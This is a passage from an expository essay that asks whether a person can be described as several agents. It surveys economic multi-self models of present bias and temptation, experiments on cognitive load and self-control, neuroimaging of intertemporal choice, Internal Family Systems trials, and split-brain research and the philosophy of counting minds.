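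We can easily understand how one person's wish can cause another person to act without being the other person's reason. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, and you come in to look at it, my wish caused your visit but was not your reason for it. Davidson concludes that we can explain irrationality only if a single mind has parts that affect one another in this way. He draws a boundary between parts wherever one mental event causes another without being a reason for it. Each part has its own supporting beliefs and desires, and is more consistent than the whole mind. But the parts can overlap, and Davidson denies that each part must contain a little agent.

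The philosopher John Heil objected that such cases can be explained more simply, without a divided mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against him, but one of Davidson's examples supports Heil's objection. When someone hums a tune to remember a name, the memory has a mental cause that isn't a reason for it. Davidson mentions this to show that such causes are not always irrational, but it also suggests that they can operate within an undivided mind. If they can, the man's desire could override his principle without belonging to a separate part. If Davidson still draws a boundary there, the claim that the mind has two parts only restates the fact that a cause was not a reason.

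Davidson noticed another difficulty, which Masako Ota raises as an objection to him in *How Are Irrational Beliefs Explained?* (2005). He held that we can work out what someone believes only by assuming that her beliefs mostly fit together, but dividing her mind into parts allows them not to. He answers that this is a matter of degree, since we can make sense of small inconsistencies when most of her beliefs are consistent. That seems right, but it limits how far anyone can divide a mind and still say what its parts believe.

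### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

Economists arrived at the idea of a divided self from a numerical pattern. Suppose someone gives money she receives today a weight of 1 and money received on any later day a weight of 0.5.

| Choice | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10 in 30 days or 15 in 31 days | 5 | 7.5 |

She takes 10 today over 15 tomorrow, but she prefers 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days. If she can choose again on the thirtieth day, she will switch to the 10. This switch is called a preference reversal, and the extra weight she gives to today is called present bias. Someone who discounts each day of delay at the same rate would not reverse. If each day of delay multiplied the value by 0.6, 15 tomorrow would be worth 9, so she would take the 10 today. Adding a month's delay to both options would shrink their values by the same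 factor, so she would still prefer the 10.

The simplest account of the reversal is that she is one agent who discounts in this way. It adds one number to the textbook agent without dividing the agent into parts. It also fits the alarm clock example, because at eleven both the sleep and the early start are in the future, while at six the sleep is available now.

The economist Robert Strotz, who analysed the problem in 1955, preferred to think of a person as a series of individuals, each of whom makes one choice. He compared them to brothers who take turns managing an estate. Each self cares about the later selves, but less than they care about themselves, so it tries to anticipate what they will do.

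Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, discuss an example in which someone can write a report on any of four evenings, at a cost in lost pleasure of 3, 5, 8 or 13. Suppose that the reward comes later and is large enough for even the last self to do the work. With a weight of 0.5 on later costs, we can work backwards:

1. On the third evening, writing costs 8, while leaving it to the fourth costs half of 13, or 6.5. The third self leaves it.
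2. The second self knows this, so it compares 5 with 6.5 and writes the report.
3. The first self compares 3 with half of 5, or 2.5, and leaves the report to the second.

She therefore writes it on the second evening. If she doesn't foresee her reluctance, and each evening expects to write it the next, she puts it off until the fourth and loses 13.

These predictions don't favour several selves over one present-biased agent, because a woman who knows her own habits would make the same calculation about what she will do on Wednesday and Thursday. Treating her as a different self each evening attributes the later choices to different agents but doesn't change the choices themselves.

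### A planner and her doers

Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler thought that describing a person as a series of selves leaves out self-control. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1978), they imagine a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but at dinner time wants meat. If he shops at three, knowing that his taste will change, his afternoon self could impose its preference by buying fish, but we have no reason to think that it should. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. He regards his restaurant preferences as a mistake, so it makes sense for him to telephone his order in the afternoon.

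Shefrin and Thaler therefore describe a person as an organisation with one planner and many doers. Each doer controls spending in one period and cares only about enjoying that period. Total income is fixed, so whatever one doer spends is lost to the others. The planner consumes nothing, but she cares how satisfied each doer is. She resembles the owner of a firm whose employees have interests of their own. The article was published in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described the model in its account of Thaler's work when he won the economics prize.

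If people resemble organisations, they should use similar methods of control, and Shefrin and Thaler point to savings schemes that restrict the saver. For many years, Christmas clubs took regular deposits and paid no interest. A textbook consumer can never gain from having fewer options, so she would choose an ordinary savings account. A planner who doesn't trust her doers might well join the club, but so might a single present-biased agent who foresees that she would otherwise spend the money before Christmas. The clubs are therefore evidence against the textbook model of the consumer, but they don't count against describing the saver as one agent.

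The planner lets the model describe conflict within a single moment. In the series of selves, the self in charge does what it wants, so nobody ever resists temptation. In the planner-doer model, someone can sit beside a cake, want it badly, refuse it and find refusing unpleasant. A competing one-agent model must be able to describe this too.

### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes how the series of selves could cooperate without a planner. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) treats the self as a population whose members bargain over time. In his model, a reward's value falls smoothly with delay, in proportion to 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay and k measures impatience. A single drop after today, with a weight of 0.5, is enough to show how the bargaining works.

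The selves can't meet, but each can see what the earlier ones did and take it as a precedent. Suppose the woman will face the choice between 10 now and 15 a day later three times, a week apart. If she considers only today's choice, she takes the 10. If she expects to repeat today's choice the other two times, taking the 10 each time is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 to her today, while waiting each time is worth 7.5 × 3 = 22.5, so she waits, although her discounting hasn't changed. With only one later choice, the two policies would tie at 15.

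The bargain is easy to break, because each self would do best if it took the 10 and all the others waited. A birthday can serve as an excuse, since eating cake then sets no precedent for ordinary days. This is a good reason to adopt a rule with few arguable exceptions, such as never drinking alone instead of never drinking too much.

Of the multi-self accounts, this one seems the most informative about how to change behaviour. It focuses on which choices a person groups together, not only on how impatient she is. But we can also describe her as a single agent who uses her behaviour today as evidence of how she will behave later. Someone who has kept to a diet for a year has better evidence that she will keep to it tomorrow than someone who has just broken it. We would need evidence of separate memories or aims to prefer describing a person as several agents.

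### How two selves become one

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine also model a person as a patient self and a series of short-sighted ones, but they define the loss of pleasure from self-control precisely enough to show what the division adds. In each period, the long-run self moves first and can alter the short-run self's preferences, which lowers the pleasure of both. The short-run self then chooses whatever it likes best. The two selves agree about what is pleasant today, and their only difference is that the short-run self doesn't care about the future.

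The short-run self always chooses what it likes best, so the long-run self can obtain any action it wants by paying for the necessary change in preferences. We can therefore leave out the game and write down the price. In the simplest version, each period contributes

u(a) − γ [max u(a′) − u(a)]

to the long-run self's total. Here u(a) is the immediate pleasure of what the person does, max u(a′) is the immediate pleasure of the most tempting thing she could have done, and γ says how much self-control costs. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under four assumptions about these costs, every equilibrium of the game matches a solution to this one-agent problem, and the reverse.

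In the earlier choice between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, with γ = 0.6 and no other discounting, refusing the 10 has a self-control cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is therefore worth 15 − 6 = 9, and the person takes the 10. If both payments are a month away and she can commit to a choice now, neither brings any pleasure today, so the short-run self is indifferent. There is then no self-control cost, and she picks the 15.

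The earlier objection that we can always redescribe a committee as one agent relied on an agent who simply values doing what the committee does. This agent differs because we can write down a short formula for her cost of self-control before seeing any of her choices. She can also resist temptation and suffer for it. Fudenberg and Levine accept that we may equally read the model as describing a single self with two interacting subsystems.

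The model does make a different prediction about the report from the series of selves. It predicts that she writes the report on the first evening if self-control takes little enough effort, and never writes it if self-control takes too much. Except in a borderline case, she doesn't plan to wait for one of the evenings in between, whereas the series of selves predicts the second evening. An experiment could therefore favour one model over the other, but both are ways of dividing a person, and each has a one-agent equivalent.

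Fudenberg and Levine also use their model to explain why many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, which seems too cautious for anyone with savings. In the model, the long-run self decides at the bank how much cash to carry to a nightclub, and the short-run self spends it there. The person would spend a small win that evening, so she judges a small bet against the cash in her pocket. If she is carrying $300, a loss of $100 matters a great deal, even if she has $300,000 in the bank. She would save most of a large win, so she judges large bets against her wealth and may accept them. But Fudenberg and Levine point out that a present-biased agent with the same bank would behave identically.

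### The hamburger on the menu

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer describe temptation without dividing the person into several agents. They consider which menus someone chooses, as well as what she orders. For example, in the morning, a woman would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger. If she also prefers a restaurant with no hamburgers to one that serves both, the hamburger tempts her. If she still prefers the restaurant that serves both to one that serves only hamburgers, she expects to resist.

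They give each dish x two values. Its commitment value u(x) is what it is worth when nothing else is on offer, and its temptation value v(x) measures how strongly she craves it. The value of a menu is then

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is over all the dishes on the menu. She orders the dish with the highest sum of the two values, and the strongest temptation on the menu counts against her whether or not she gives in to it. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a commitment value of 10 and no temptation value, and the hamburger has a commitment value of 4.

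| Menu | Hamburger's temptation value is 4 | Hamburger's temptation value is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6, orders vegetarian | 4, orders hamburger |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |

If the craving is the weaker one, she resists the hamburger but is worse off than if it had not been there. She gives in to the stronger craving, and is then no better off than if she had gone to the hamburger restaurant.

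In this account, she has one set of preferences, which stays the same from morning to lunchtime and includes a dislike of being tempted. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) says that when there are finitely many periods and options, a consistent agent of this kind can reproduce all the behaviour of a present-biased one, and can also exercise self-control. Describing her this way also makes it clearer what is good for her. Removing the hamburger makes her better off if she is one person who would rather not be tempted, whereas it helps one self and harms the other if we treat her morning and lunchtime selves as separate people.

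Observers could refute this account, which rests partly on an axiom called set betweenness. The axiom requires that combining two menus never produces one that is better than the better of the two or worse than the worse. Someone who doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty may violate it. She might prefer either a menu of broccoli and cake or a menu of broccoli and crisps to one with all three, because the larger menu can satisfy whichever craving comes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness excludes plausible temptations of this sort, and they propose weaker axioms. That dispute is about what kind of temptation a person faces, and both sides can describe her as one agent.

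### Cake, fruit salad and a seven-digit number

Dividing a person into two selves might still suggest experiments that nobody would think of otherwise. If a calculating part of the mind resists temptation, giving that part something else to do should make people give in more often. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin tested this in 1999. They asked people to memorise a two-digit or seven-digit number and then walk to another room to report it. On the way, each person chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Some saw the actual desserts and others saw photographs.

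| | Two digits | Seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| Chose cake, real desserts | 41% | 63% |
| Chose cake, photographs | 42% | 45% |

The difference was statistically significant for the real desserts but not for the photographs. Confusion alone doesn't easily explain this. If the longer number had only made people choose more randomly, the share who took cake should have moved from 41% toward half, but it went well past half.

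To fit these results, Fudenberg and Levine prefer a version of their model in which each extra bit of self-control costs more than the last and memorising digits uses the same resource. This version has a surprising implication for how people choose from menus. Suppose, for illustration, that broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream give immediate pleasures of 0, 2 and 4, and are worth 20, 14 and 5 once we include their later effects. Suppose also that the cost of control is the square of the sum of the immediate pleasure forgone and any mental load.

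| Options | Broccoli | Yogurt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli and yogurt | 16 | 14 | – |
| All three | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Broccoli and yogurt, with a load of 1 | 11 | 13 | – |

A person chooses broccoli over yogurt, but switches to yogurt if ice cream is also available, because choosing broccoli would then take too much self-control. Mental load also makes her switch. If the effort of self-control rose in proportion to the temptation, adding ice cream would make broccoli and yogurt less attractive by the same amount, so she would not switch. She resembles the diner who orders steak only when the menu includes frog's legs, and her choices can be explained by one agent whose effort rises faster than the temptation. The model also predicts that more people will choose fruit over cake if they have only a small chance of receiving the dessert they pick, since they give up less by refusing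 cake.

The idea of two selves was useful here because it suggested that a memory task might affect a choice of dessert. But the result does not require two selves. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a single present-biased agent whose weight on the future falls when she is busy could also explain it. They find this explanation less natural, but it predicts the same choice of cake.

Later evidence about load and self-control is weaker than the original result suggests. A 2003 experiment by John Hinson and colleagues seemed to show that people become more impatient about money when given a memory task. Ana Franco-Watkins, Harold Pashler and Timothy Rickard (2006) reanalysed the data person by person in *Does Working Memory Load Lead to Greater Impulsivity?* and concluded that the load had mostly made choices more random. Randomness doesn't explain Shiv and Fedorikhin's 63%, but the reanalysis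 is a reason to want more than one dessert experiment before relying on their result.

Fudenberg and Levine also appealed to research in which people who had just used self-control seemed to have less of it left. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues published an attempt to replicate this effect in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. They found an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case for a reserve of self-control that runs down with use. It doesn't refute Shiv and Fedorikhin's result, because their participants had to remember the number while they chose, whereas the replication tested the effect of earlier effort.

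A further problem is that the number of short-run selves depends on how long the modeller decides each one lasts. At lunchtime, a self that lasts a day is tempted by cake it could eat that evening, but a self that lasts an hour is not. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, admit that the standard dual-self model is too sensitive to such choices, and even to adding periods in which nobody does anything. They fix this by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the future, and add a variable for how much self-control the person has used recently. These changes improve the model, but make it harder to believe that the original short-run selves corresponded to separate things in the mind.

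### One valuation system or two?

Brain evidence could in principle settle what we can't tell from people's choices alone. In *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen (2004) scanned 14 people while they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. The certificates were worth $5 to $40, and the earlier one came either the same day or weeks later. Several regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was immediate. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active than the first group of regions when people chose the later reward.

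McClure and colleagues concluded that two systems value rewards and that one of them is impatient. Fudenberg and Levine cited the study in support of their model of two selves, though they called the fit between the model and the brain crude. But a region that only registers how much someone values what she is being offered would also be more active when one of the options is immediate, because people value immediate money more.

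Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) tested this in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. They scanned 10 people who repeatedly chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of between six hours and 180 days. The immediate option never changed, so changes in brain activity from one choice to the next had to reflect the delayed one. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to work out how steeply that person discounted future rewards. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value the person placed on the delayed reward. If these regions belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied. It fell as steeply as the choices implied, and less steeply in more patient people.

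Both samples were small, but Kable and Glimcher's design is better suited to the question because it separates a reward's value from its immediacy. Their result is evidence against the idea that one brain region drives choices of money now and another drives choices of more money later, though it doesn't show that only one part of the brain is involved in self-control. In *Lateral Prefrontal Cortex and Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice*, Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) briefly disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but they rated immediate and delayed rewards about as attractive as before, and their choices between two delayed rewards did not change.

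A selective change like this would help to distinguish several parts from one. It suggests that a part of the brain helps people act on their valuations when something tempting is available. That part has a function, as a car's brake does, but nothing in the experiment shows that it has a goal of its own. The regions in these studies also work in an intact brain, unlike the hemispheres of patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between them. The evidence so far seems to fit one agent with a separate control mechanism better than it fits a planner and a sleeper with rival aims.

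### Does therapy show that the parts exist?

Internal Family Systems goes much further than the economists. Richard Schwartz, an American family therapist, developed it in the 1980s after clients described their inner lives in terms of parts. In his account, a person has parts called exiles, managers and firefighters, and also a Self, which is not a part and is naturally calm, curious and compassionate. The therapist helps the client address each part from the Self, ask what it is afraid of, and persuade it to give up an extreme role.

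Several trials have tested whether this helps. Nancy Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to nine months of the therapy or to an education programme. At the end, those who had the therapy reported less pain and better physical function. A year later, they still had fewer symptoms of depression and less self-assessed joint pain, but there was no lasting difference in anxiety or disease activity. Shelley Haddock and colleagues (2017) compared the therapy with established treatments in 37 female students with depression. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, though a trial that small could easily have missed one. In a study by Hilary Hodgdon and colleagues (2022), most of 17 adults with post-traumatic stress disorder improved considerably, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have improved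 anyway.

These results are encouraging but do not test whether anybody has parts. The arthritis patients received months of attention and support that an education programme does not provide, and they practised treating themselves kindly. A better trial would give two groups the same hours with the same therapists, and ask one to speak to "the part that is angry" and the other to describe "my anger". If the first group did better, that would show that talking about parts helps. It might help because people find it easier to be patient with someone else than with themselves, which could happen whether or not they have parts. Similarly, some of Haddock's students recovered with cognitive behavioural therapy, which treats harmful thoughts as habits a person can learn to change, but their recovery is not evidence that they had no parts.

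## Do split brains contain two agents?

A therapist who talks to a client's angry part can't tell it anything without the rest of the client hearing. In some people, though, researchers can give information to one half of the brain and not the other. A thick band of fibres, the corpus callosum, connects the left and right cerebral hemispheres, and surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading from one side to the other. Experimenters can then show something to only one hemisphere and see whether the other acts on it, which is the same test as telling one of Aunt Vera's two writers that the savings bank has closed.

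### Showing something to half a brain

Surgeons performed the operation as early as 1940, but for about twenty years researchers thought it hardly affected the mind. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter (2018) describes how this view changed with Bill Jenkins, who had the operation in 1962. A psychologist asked him to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. Jenkins used both hands, as the test required, and scored zero. Joseph Bogen, a neurosurgeon, and Michael Gazzaniga, a graduate student, asked him to try with his left hand alone, and he succeeded. The psychologist saw no point in this, because he was testing Jenkins, who had two hands. Bogen and Gazzaniga wanted to test Jenkins's right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand.

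They knew of experiments on cats and monkeys by Gazzaniga's supervisor, Roger Sperry, and his colleagues. If a surgeon cuts both the corpus callosum and the place where the optic nerves cross, each eye sends signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. After this surgery, an animal could learn to choose O's over X's with one eye open and X's over O's with the other, without interference.

Human patients keep the crossing between their optic nerves, so covering one eye does not limit what they see to one hemisphere. But whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and whatever lies to the right goes to the left. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to only one hemisphere by asking the patient to look at a dot on a screen and briefly flashing the picture to one side of it. Each hemisphere also receives detailed touch information from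 the opposite hand and mainly controls that hand. In most patients, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

In an experiment that Sperry described in 1968, a dollar sign appeared on the left of the screen and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark. He then closed his eyes and used his left hand to draw what he had seen. He drew a dollar sign but, with his eyes still closed, said without hesitation that he had drawn a question mark. He corrected himself only when he opened his eyes and saw the paper.

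In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had information about the shovel but none about the snow.

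Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a similar reaction in a patient, TJ. She could not even arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Patients like these sincerely explain actions whose causes they don't know, so a patient's statement that she still feels like one person is rather weak evidence that she is one agent.

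### What the two-agent description predicts

If we treat each hemisphere as an agent that wants to do what the experimenter asks and knows only what it has seen, we can predict what the patient says, what he draws and what mistake he makes about the drawing. We can do this even though Bennett and Hacker would object that only the patient sees anything.

A one-agent description has trouble explaining why the patient drew a dollar sign but said he had drawn a question mark. If he saw both symbols but can't name things on the left, that would explain why he didn't say "dollar sign", but not why he would say "question mark" after deliberately drawing a dollar sign. If we add that he didn't know what he was drawing, then whatever guided his left hand had information that the rest of him lacked, which is most of what the two-agent description claims.

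*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes another example, a patient called J.W. When one of his hemispheres received the word "bow" and the other "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow, which he could have done by combining the words or by drawing each one separately. When his right hemisphere received "hot" and his left "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. An agent who knew both words would probably have drawn a sausage in a bun at least once. The drawing also shows that either hemisphere can sometimes guide the left hand, so we can't always tell which hemisphere is in control from the hand a patient uses.

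We can explain the dollar sign from the design stance too. Information about it reached the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, but not the left hemisphere, which controls speech. This account predicts the same result without mentioning beliefs or goals. The design stance is less helpful with the shovel. We can predict from a diagram of the connections that the left hand will respond to the snow, but to guess which picture it will choose, we have to ask what goes with snow.

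To be a subagent, a hemisphere needs a goal as well as separate information. Some of the best evidence for goals comes from patients who found ways around the experiments' restrictions. An experimenter would show a word such as "cat" to the right hemisphere and ask the patient to name it. Sometimes a finger of the left hand would then write on the back of the right hand, where the left hemisphere could feel the letters, until the experimenter told the patient not to write.

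The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith finds this persuasive. In his review of Schechter's book, he considers whether the writing might be a compulsion, as in some other patients whose hands move against their wishes. But the finger wrote where the message would get through, not on the table. An experimenter could test this further by putting the right hand out of reach. If the left hand found another way to pass on the word, it would be changing its means to reach the same goal, as Romeo does at the wall.

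The hemispheres occasionally seem to have conflicting goals as well. Patients complain that the left hand unbuttons a shirt while the right hand is buttoning it, pushes away something they are reading, or takes supermarket items they don't intend to buy. These reports come from daily life, where nobody controlled what each hemisphere knew.

### How two hemispheres can behave like one agent

Most of the time, split-brain patients behave like anybody else, and their friends and families notice little change. This is weaker evidence for a single agent than it seems, because the hemispheres share a body and a past, hear the same conversations, and can both see an object if the patient moves her eyes. Two agents who almost always have the same information and want the same things will seldom behave differently from one. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, also point out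 that nobody has systematically observed these patients outside experiments. But if a patient behaves like one agent in everyday life, describing her as two doesn't help us predict what she will do there.

The hemispheres can also exchange information by cross-cueing, in which a movement produced by one hemisphere gives the other a clue. Writing on the hand is an obvious case, but a slight movement of the eyes or face might be enough. A patient called L.B. could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". If the number was seven, his right hemisphere only had to produce some signal when the counting reached seven, not transmit the word itself. Volz and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the signal involved tiny muscle movements or passed through deeper connections in the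 brain, which the operation leaves intact.

In another experiment, researchers flashed a digit to the right hemisphere of a patient called Joe and trained him to play a guessing game. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he reached the right answer. This resembles a conversation between two agents. De Haan and colleagues suggest that Joe may instead have known the digit all along but found it hard to say, and that guessing helped him find the word. Asking him to bet on each guess before his hand moved might separate these explanations. If the speaking agent already knew the digit, he should bet more on the correct guess than on the others.

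Some information passes between the hemispheres without any obvious cue. Most patients can't say whether shapes on opposite sides of the screen match, but they can say whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots that flash one after the other seem to move. So the hemispheres may share the information needed for some tasks but not for others.

### Pinto's two patients

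Pinto, Neville and colleagues challenged the textbook account more directly in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum was cut. Like other split-brain patients, neither could compare things on opposite sides of the screen. But both could tell when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting where it was, how it was oriented and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words. This was true even when they felt confident, so they don't seem to have been guessing unconsciously.

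Pinto and colleagues concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. On this view, the patient is still one agent, who receives two streams of information but can't combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

Two patients are enough to refute the claim that every split-brain patient follows the textbook pattern, but too few to estimate how many do. Both had their operations decades earlier, and Discover reports that Pinto and colleagues considered the possibility that such patients had developed ways to reintegrate information over time.

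Volz and colleagues offered three other explanations: cross-cueing, deeper connections that carry rough information about location, and control of a hand by the hemisphere on the same side. Pinto and colleagues replied that patients pointing to a location were no slower when the answer seemed to require information from the other hemisphere. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could make cueing very fast. They also noted that Pinto and colleagues had not published reaction times for spoken answers, which hand control could not explain. In earlier research, patients choosing between two numbers took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one on the left than one on the right. A similar delay in Pinto's patients would suggest that information was being relayed.

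The patients' failure to compare shapes is a problem for both sides. A single agent who knows there is a circle on the left and a square on the right should be able to tell that they differ. If two agents can cue each other well enough to name either shape, one of them should be able to compare the shape it sees with the one it learns about from the other. Perhaps a patient can pass on one answer at a time, but not while dealing with a second shape. Nobody seems to have a fully satisfactory explanation.

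Volz and colleagues also cite evidence that the hemispheres work in parallel. Split-brain patients found a target in a visual display about twice as fast when the display covered both sides of the screen as when it was all on one side. People who had not had the operation were no faster when the display was divided. This is good evidence for two separate searches, but many unconscious processes run in parallel in an ordinary brain, and nobody counts each of them as an agent.

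### A centimetre of fibres

The newest evidence comes from four patients whom Bekir and colleagues tested. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them but had left about a centimetre at the back in the fourth, BT. The researchers compared tasks that one hemisphere could do alone with tasks that required information from the other. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| | BT (partly cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
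|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Says how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Feels a touch, shows where on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Feels a touch, shows where on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Names an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
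| Names an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's results for touch are hard to explain as chance or numbness, because she located every touch when she could answer with the same hand. Other results are less clear, such as NR's three correct names out of five. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure, because someone guessing among five objects would do that well slightly more than 5% of the time. But that doesn't show that he was guessing, and a few more trials might have changed their conclusion.

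Results from these three patients contradict any claim that the hemispheres always remain unified after a complete cut. Pinto and colleagues may still be right about their own two patients, who did different tests and had much longer to adapt. Bekir and colleagues tested NR six months after surgery, LJ after about two years and TJ after almost three.

BT's results surprised the researchers, who expected him to do well only on the visual tasks because the back of the corpus callosum is supposed to carry visual information. All four patients still had the deeper connections between their hemispheres, which suggests that BT's remaining callosal fibres explain his performance. Brain scans of this group of patients in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* support the same conclusion. Time since surgery may also matter. BT's first tests came almost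 six years after his operation, while some earlier patients with a similar remnant had trouble with certain tasks when tested within months of surgery.

So we can't count agents by measuring how much of the connection a surgeon has cut. BT has lost most of it, yet a two-agent description of him gives worse predictions than a one-agent description. The two-agent description gives much better predictions for TJ, at least in these tests.

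### Is there a whole number of minds?

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered several ways to count the minds of a split-brain patient and found none of them acceptable. If the right hemisphere is only an automaton, it is odd that it can match a picture to a word and apparently try to pass on a message. If the patient has two minds, it is odd that they function so smoothly in daily life. If the patient has one mind at home but two in the laboratory, sitting in front of a screen must be enough to divide a mind. Polcyn, in *Split Brains*, explains that Nagel and Derek Parfit both concluded that the question has no answer, because there is no countable number of minds.

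The two hemispheres might also share some experiences but not others, which philosophers call partial unity. Suppose a frightening picture reaches only the right hemisphere, and the patient becomes uneasy without being able to say why. The unease might be experienced together with what each hemisphere sees, even though the two sights are not experienced together. Godfrey-Smith thinks Schechter should have given partial unity more attention, though he agrees that the evidence for it is unclear. Schechter argues that one hemisphere's reaction could produce a second, similar feeling in the other, just as one person's alarm can frighten another.

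Schechter thinks we can count the minds in at least some patients. She concludes that patients such as P.S. and J.W. contain two thinkers, each with its own experiences and intentions, because the hemispheres' mental states affect each other mostly indirectly, for example when the left hemisphere receives information about something the left hand has drawn. She does not claim this about everyone who has had the operation, and doubts that it is true of a patient called N.G., whose hemispheres seem less independent.

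Yet Schechter holds that the two thinkers make up one person, because neither can tell itself apart from the other. She observes on The Brains Blog that a patient who can't explain what her left hand did may say she must have done it unconsciously, but never says that somebody else did it. Each thinker identifies with the whole human being, and Schechter argues that this makes them one person. We know much less about how the right hemisphere thinks of itself, because it can say so little, but it can recognise a photograph of the patient as well as the left hemisphere can.

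Other philosophers, including Tim Bayne and David Chalmers, have argued that the patient is a single subject whose experience remains unified, a view that *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* examines. On this view, she experiences both the dollar sign and the question mark, but she can't use both in everything she says and does. People who have not had the operation also seem to experience or remember more than they can report, but they don't confidently deny having seen something while one of their hands draws it.

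De Haan, Pinto, Volz, Schechter, Bayne and their colleagues agree that the evidence can't yet settle how many conscious agents there are in a split-brain patient. They propose asking a patient to choose one of four things to imagine, and using a brain scanner to read each hemisphere's choice. If the choices matched only about a quarter of the time, as independent random choices would, that would be evidence against a single mind making every choice. A perfect match would be less conclusive, because two agents who had shared a life might both prefer to imagine the same thing.

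### Agents, subjects and moral claims

In a split-brain patient, we can count the agents that help us predict her behaviour, the subjects that experience something, or the beings that have moral claims on us. These numbers may differ. If the right hemisphere were an unconscious automaton, treating it as an agent that had seen a dollar sign would still help us predict what the left hand draws. There would then be two agents but only one subject. Conversely, someone who is awake but completely paralysed is a subject even though she does nothing for us to predict.

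Success with the intentional stance therefore shows only how many agents it is useful to posit. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could do so much without being conscious. They may be right, but their argument also assumes something about which abilities require consciousness. That assumption is easy to overlook. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) announced the research on partly cut brains under a headline saying that minimal connections can unify consciousness, but BT's answers show only that his hemispheres share information.

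Whether the right hemisphere is a separate subject also matters morally. Suppose it is, and it finds the experiments unpleasant while the patient cheerfully agrees aloud to another session. If anything that can suffer has a moral claim on us, we should give some weight to the right hemisphere's discomfort, even though it can't refuse. But if the patient promises to come back on Tuesday, one promise is enough. Schechter's view treats the patient as one person, whom we can hold to her promise, and leaves open whether that person contains two beings who can suffer.

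Dennett would probably object to separating agents from subjects. He denied that there must be a deeper fact that decides between two equally good interpretations of a person. He would say that once we know everything each hemisphere can notice, remember, want and do, and how each affects the other, there is no further fact about whether each is a subject. He would also expect some cases to fall between one subject and two.

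His critics will reply that a pain either hurts somebody or does not, however we describe the patient. Dennett could answer that being in pain consists of reactions we can investigate, such as distress, distraction and efforts to make it stop. Even on his view, though, predicting which symbol a hand will draw tells us very little about these reactions. We can predict a chess computer's moves in the same way without assuming that it is distressed when it loses.

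## Do language models reason as a society of agents?

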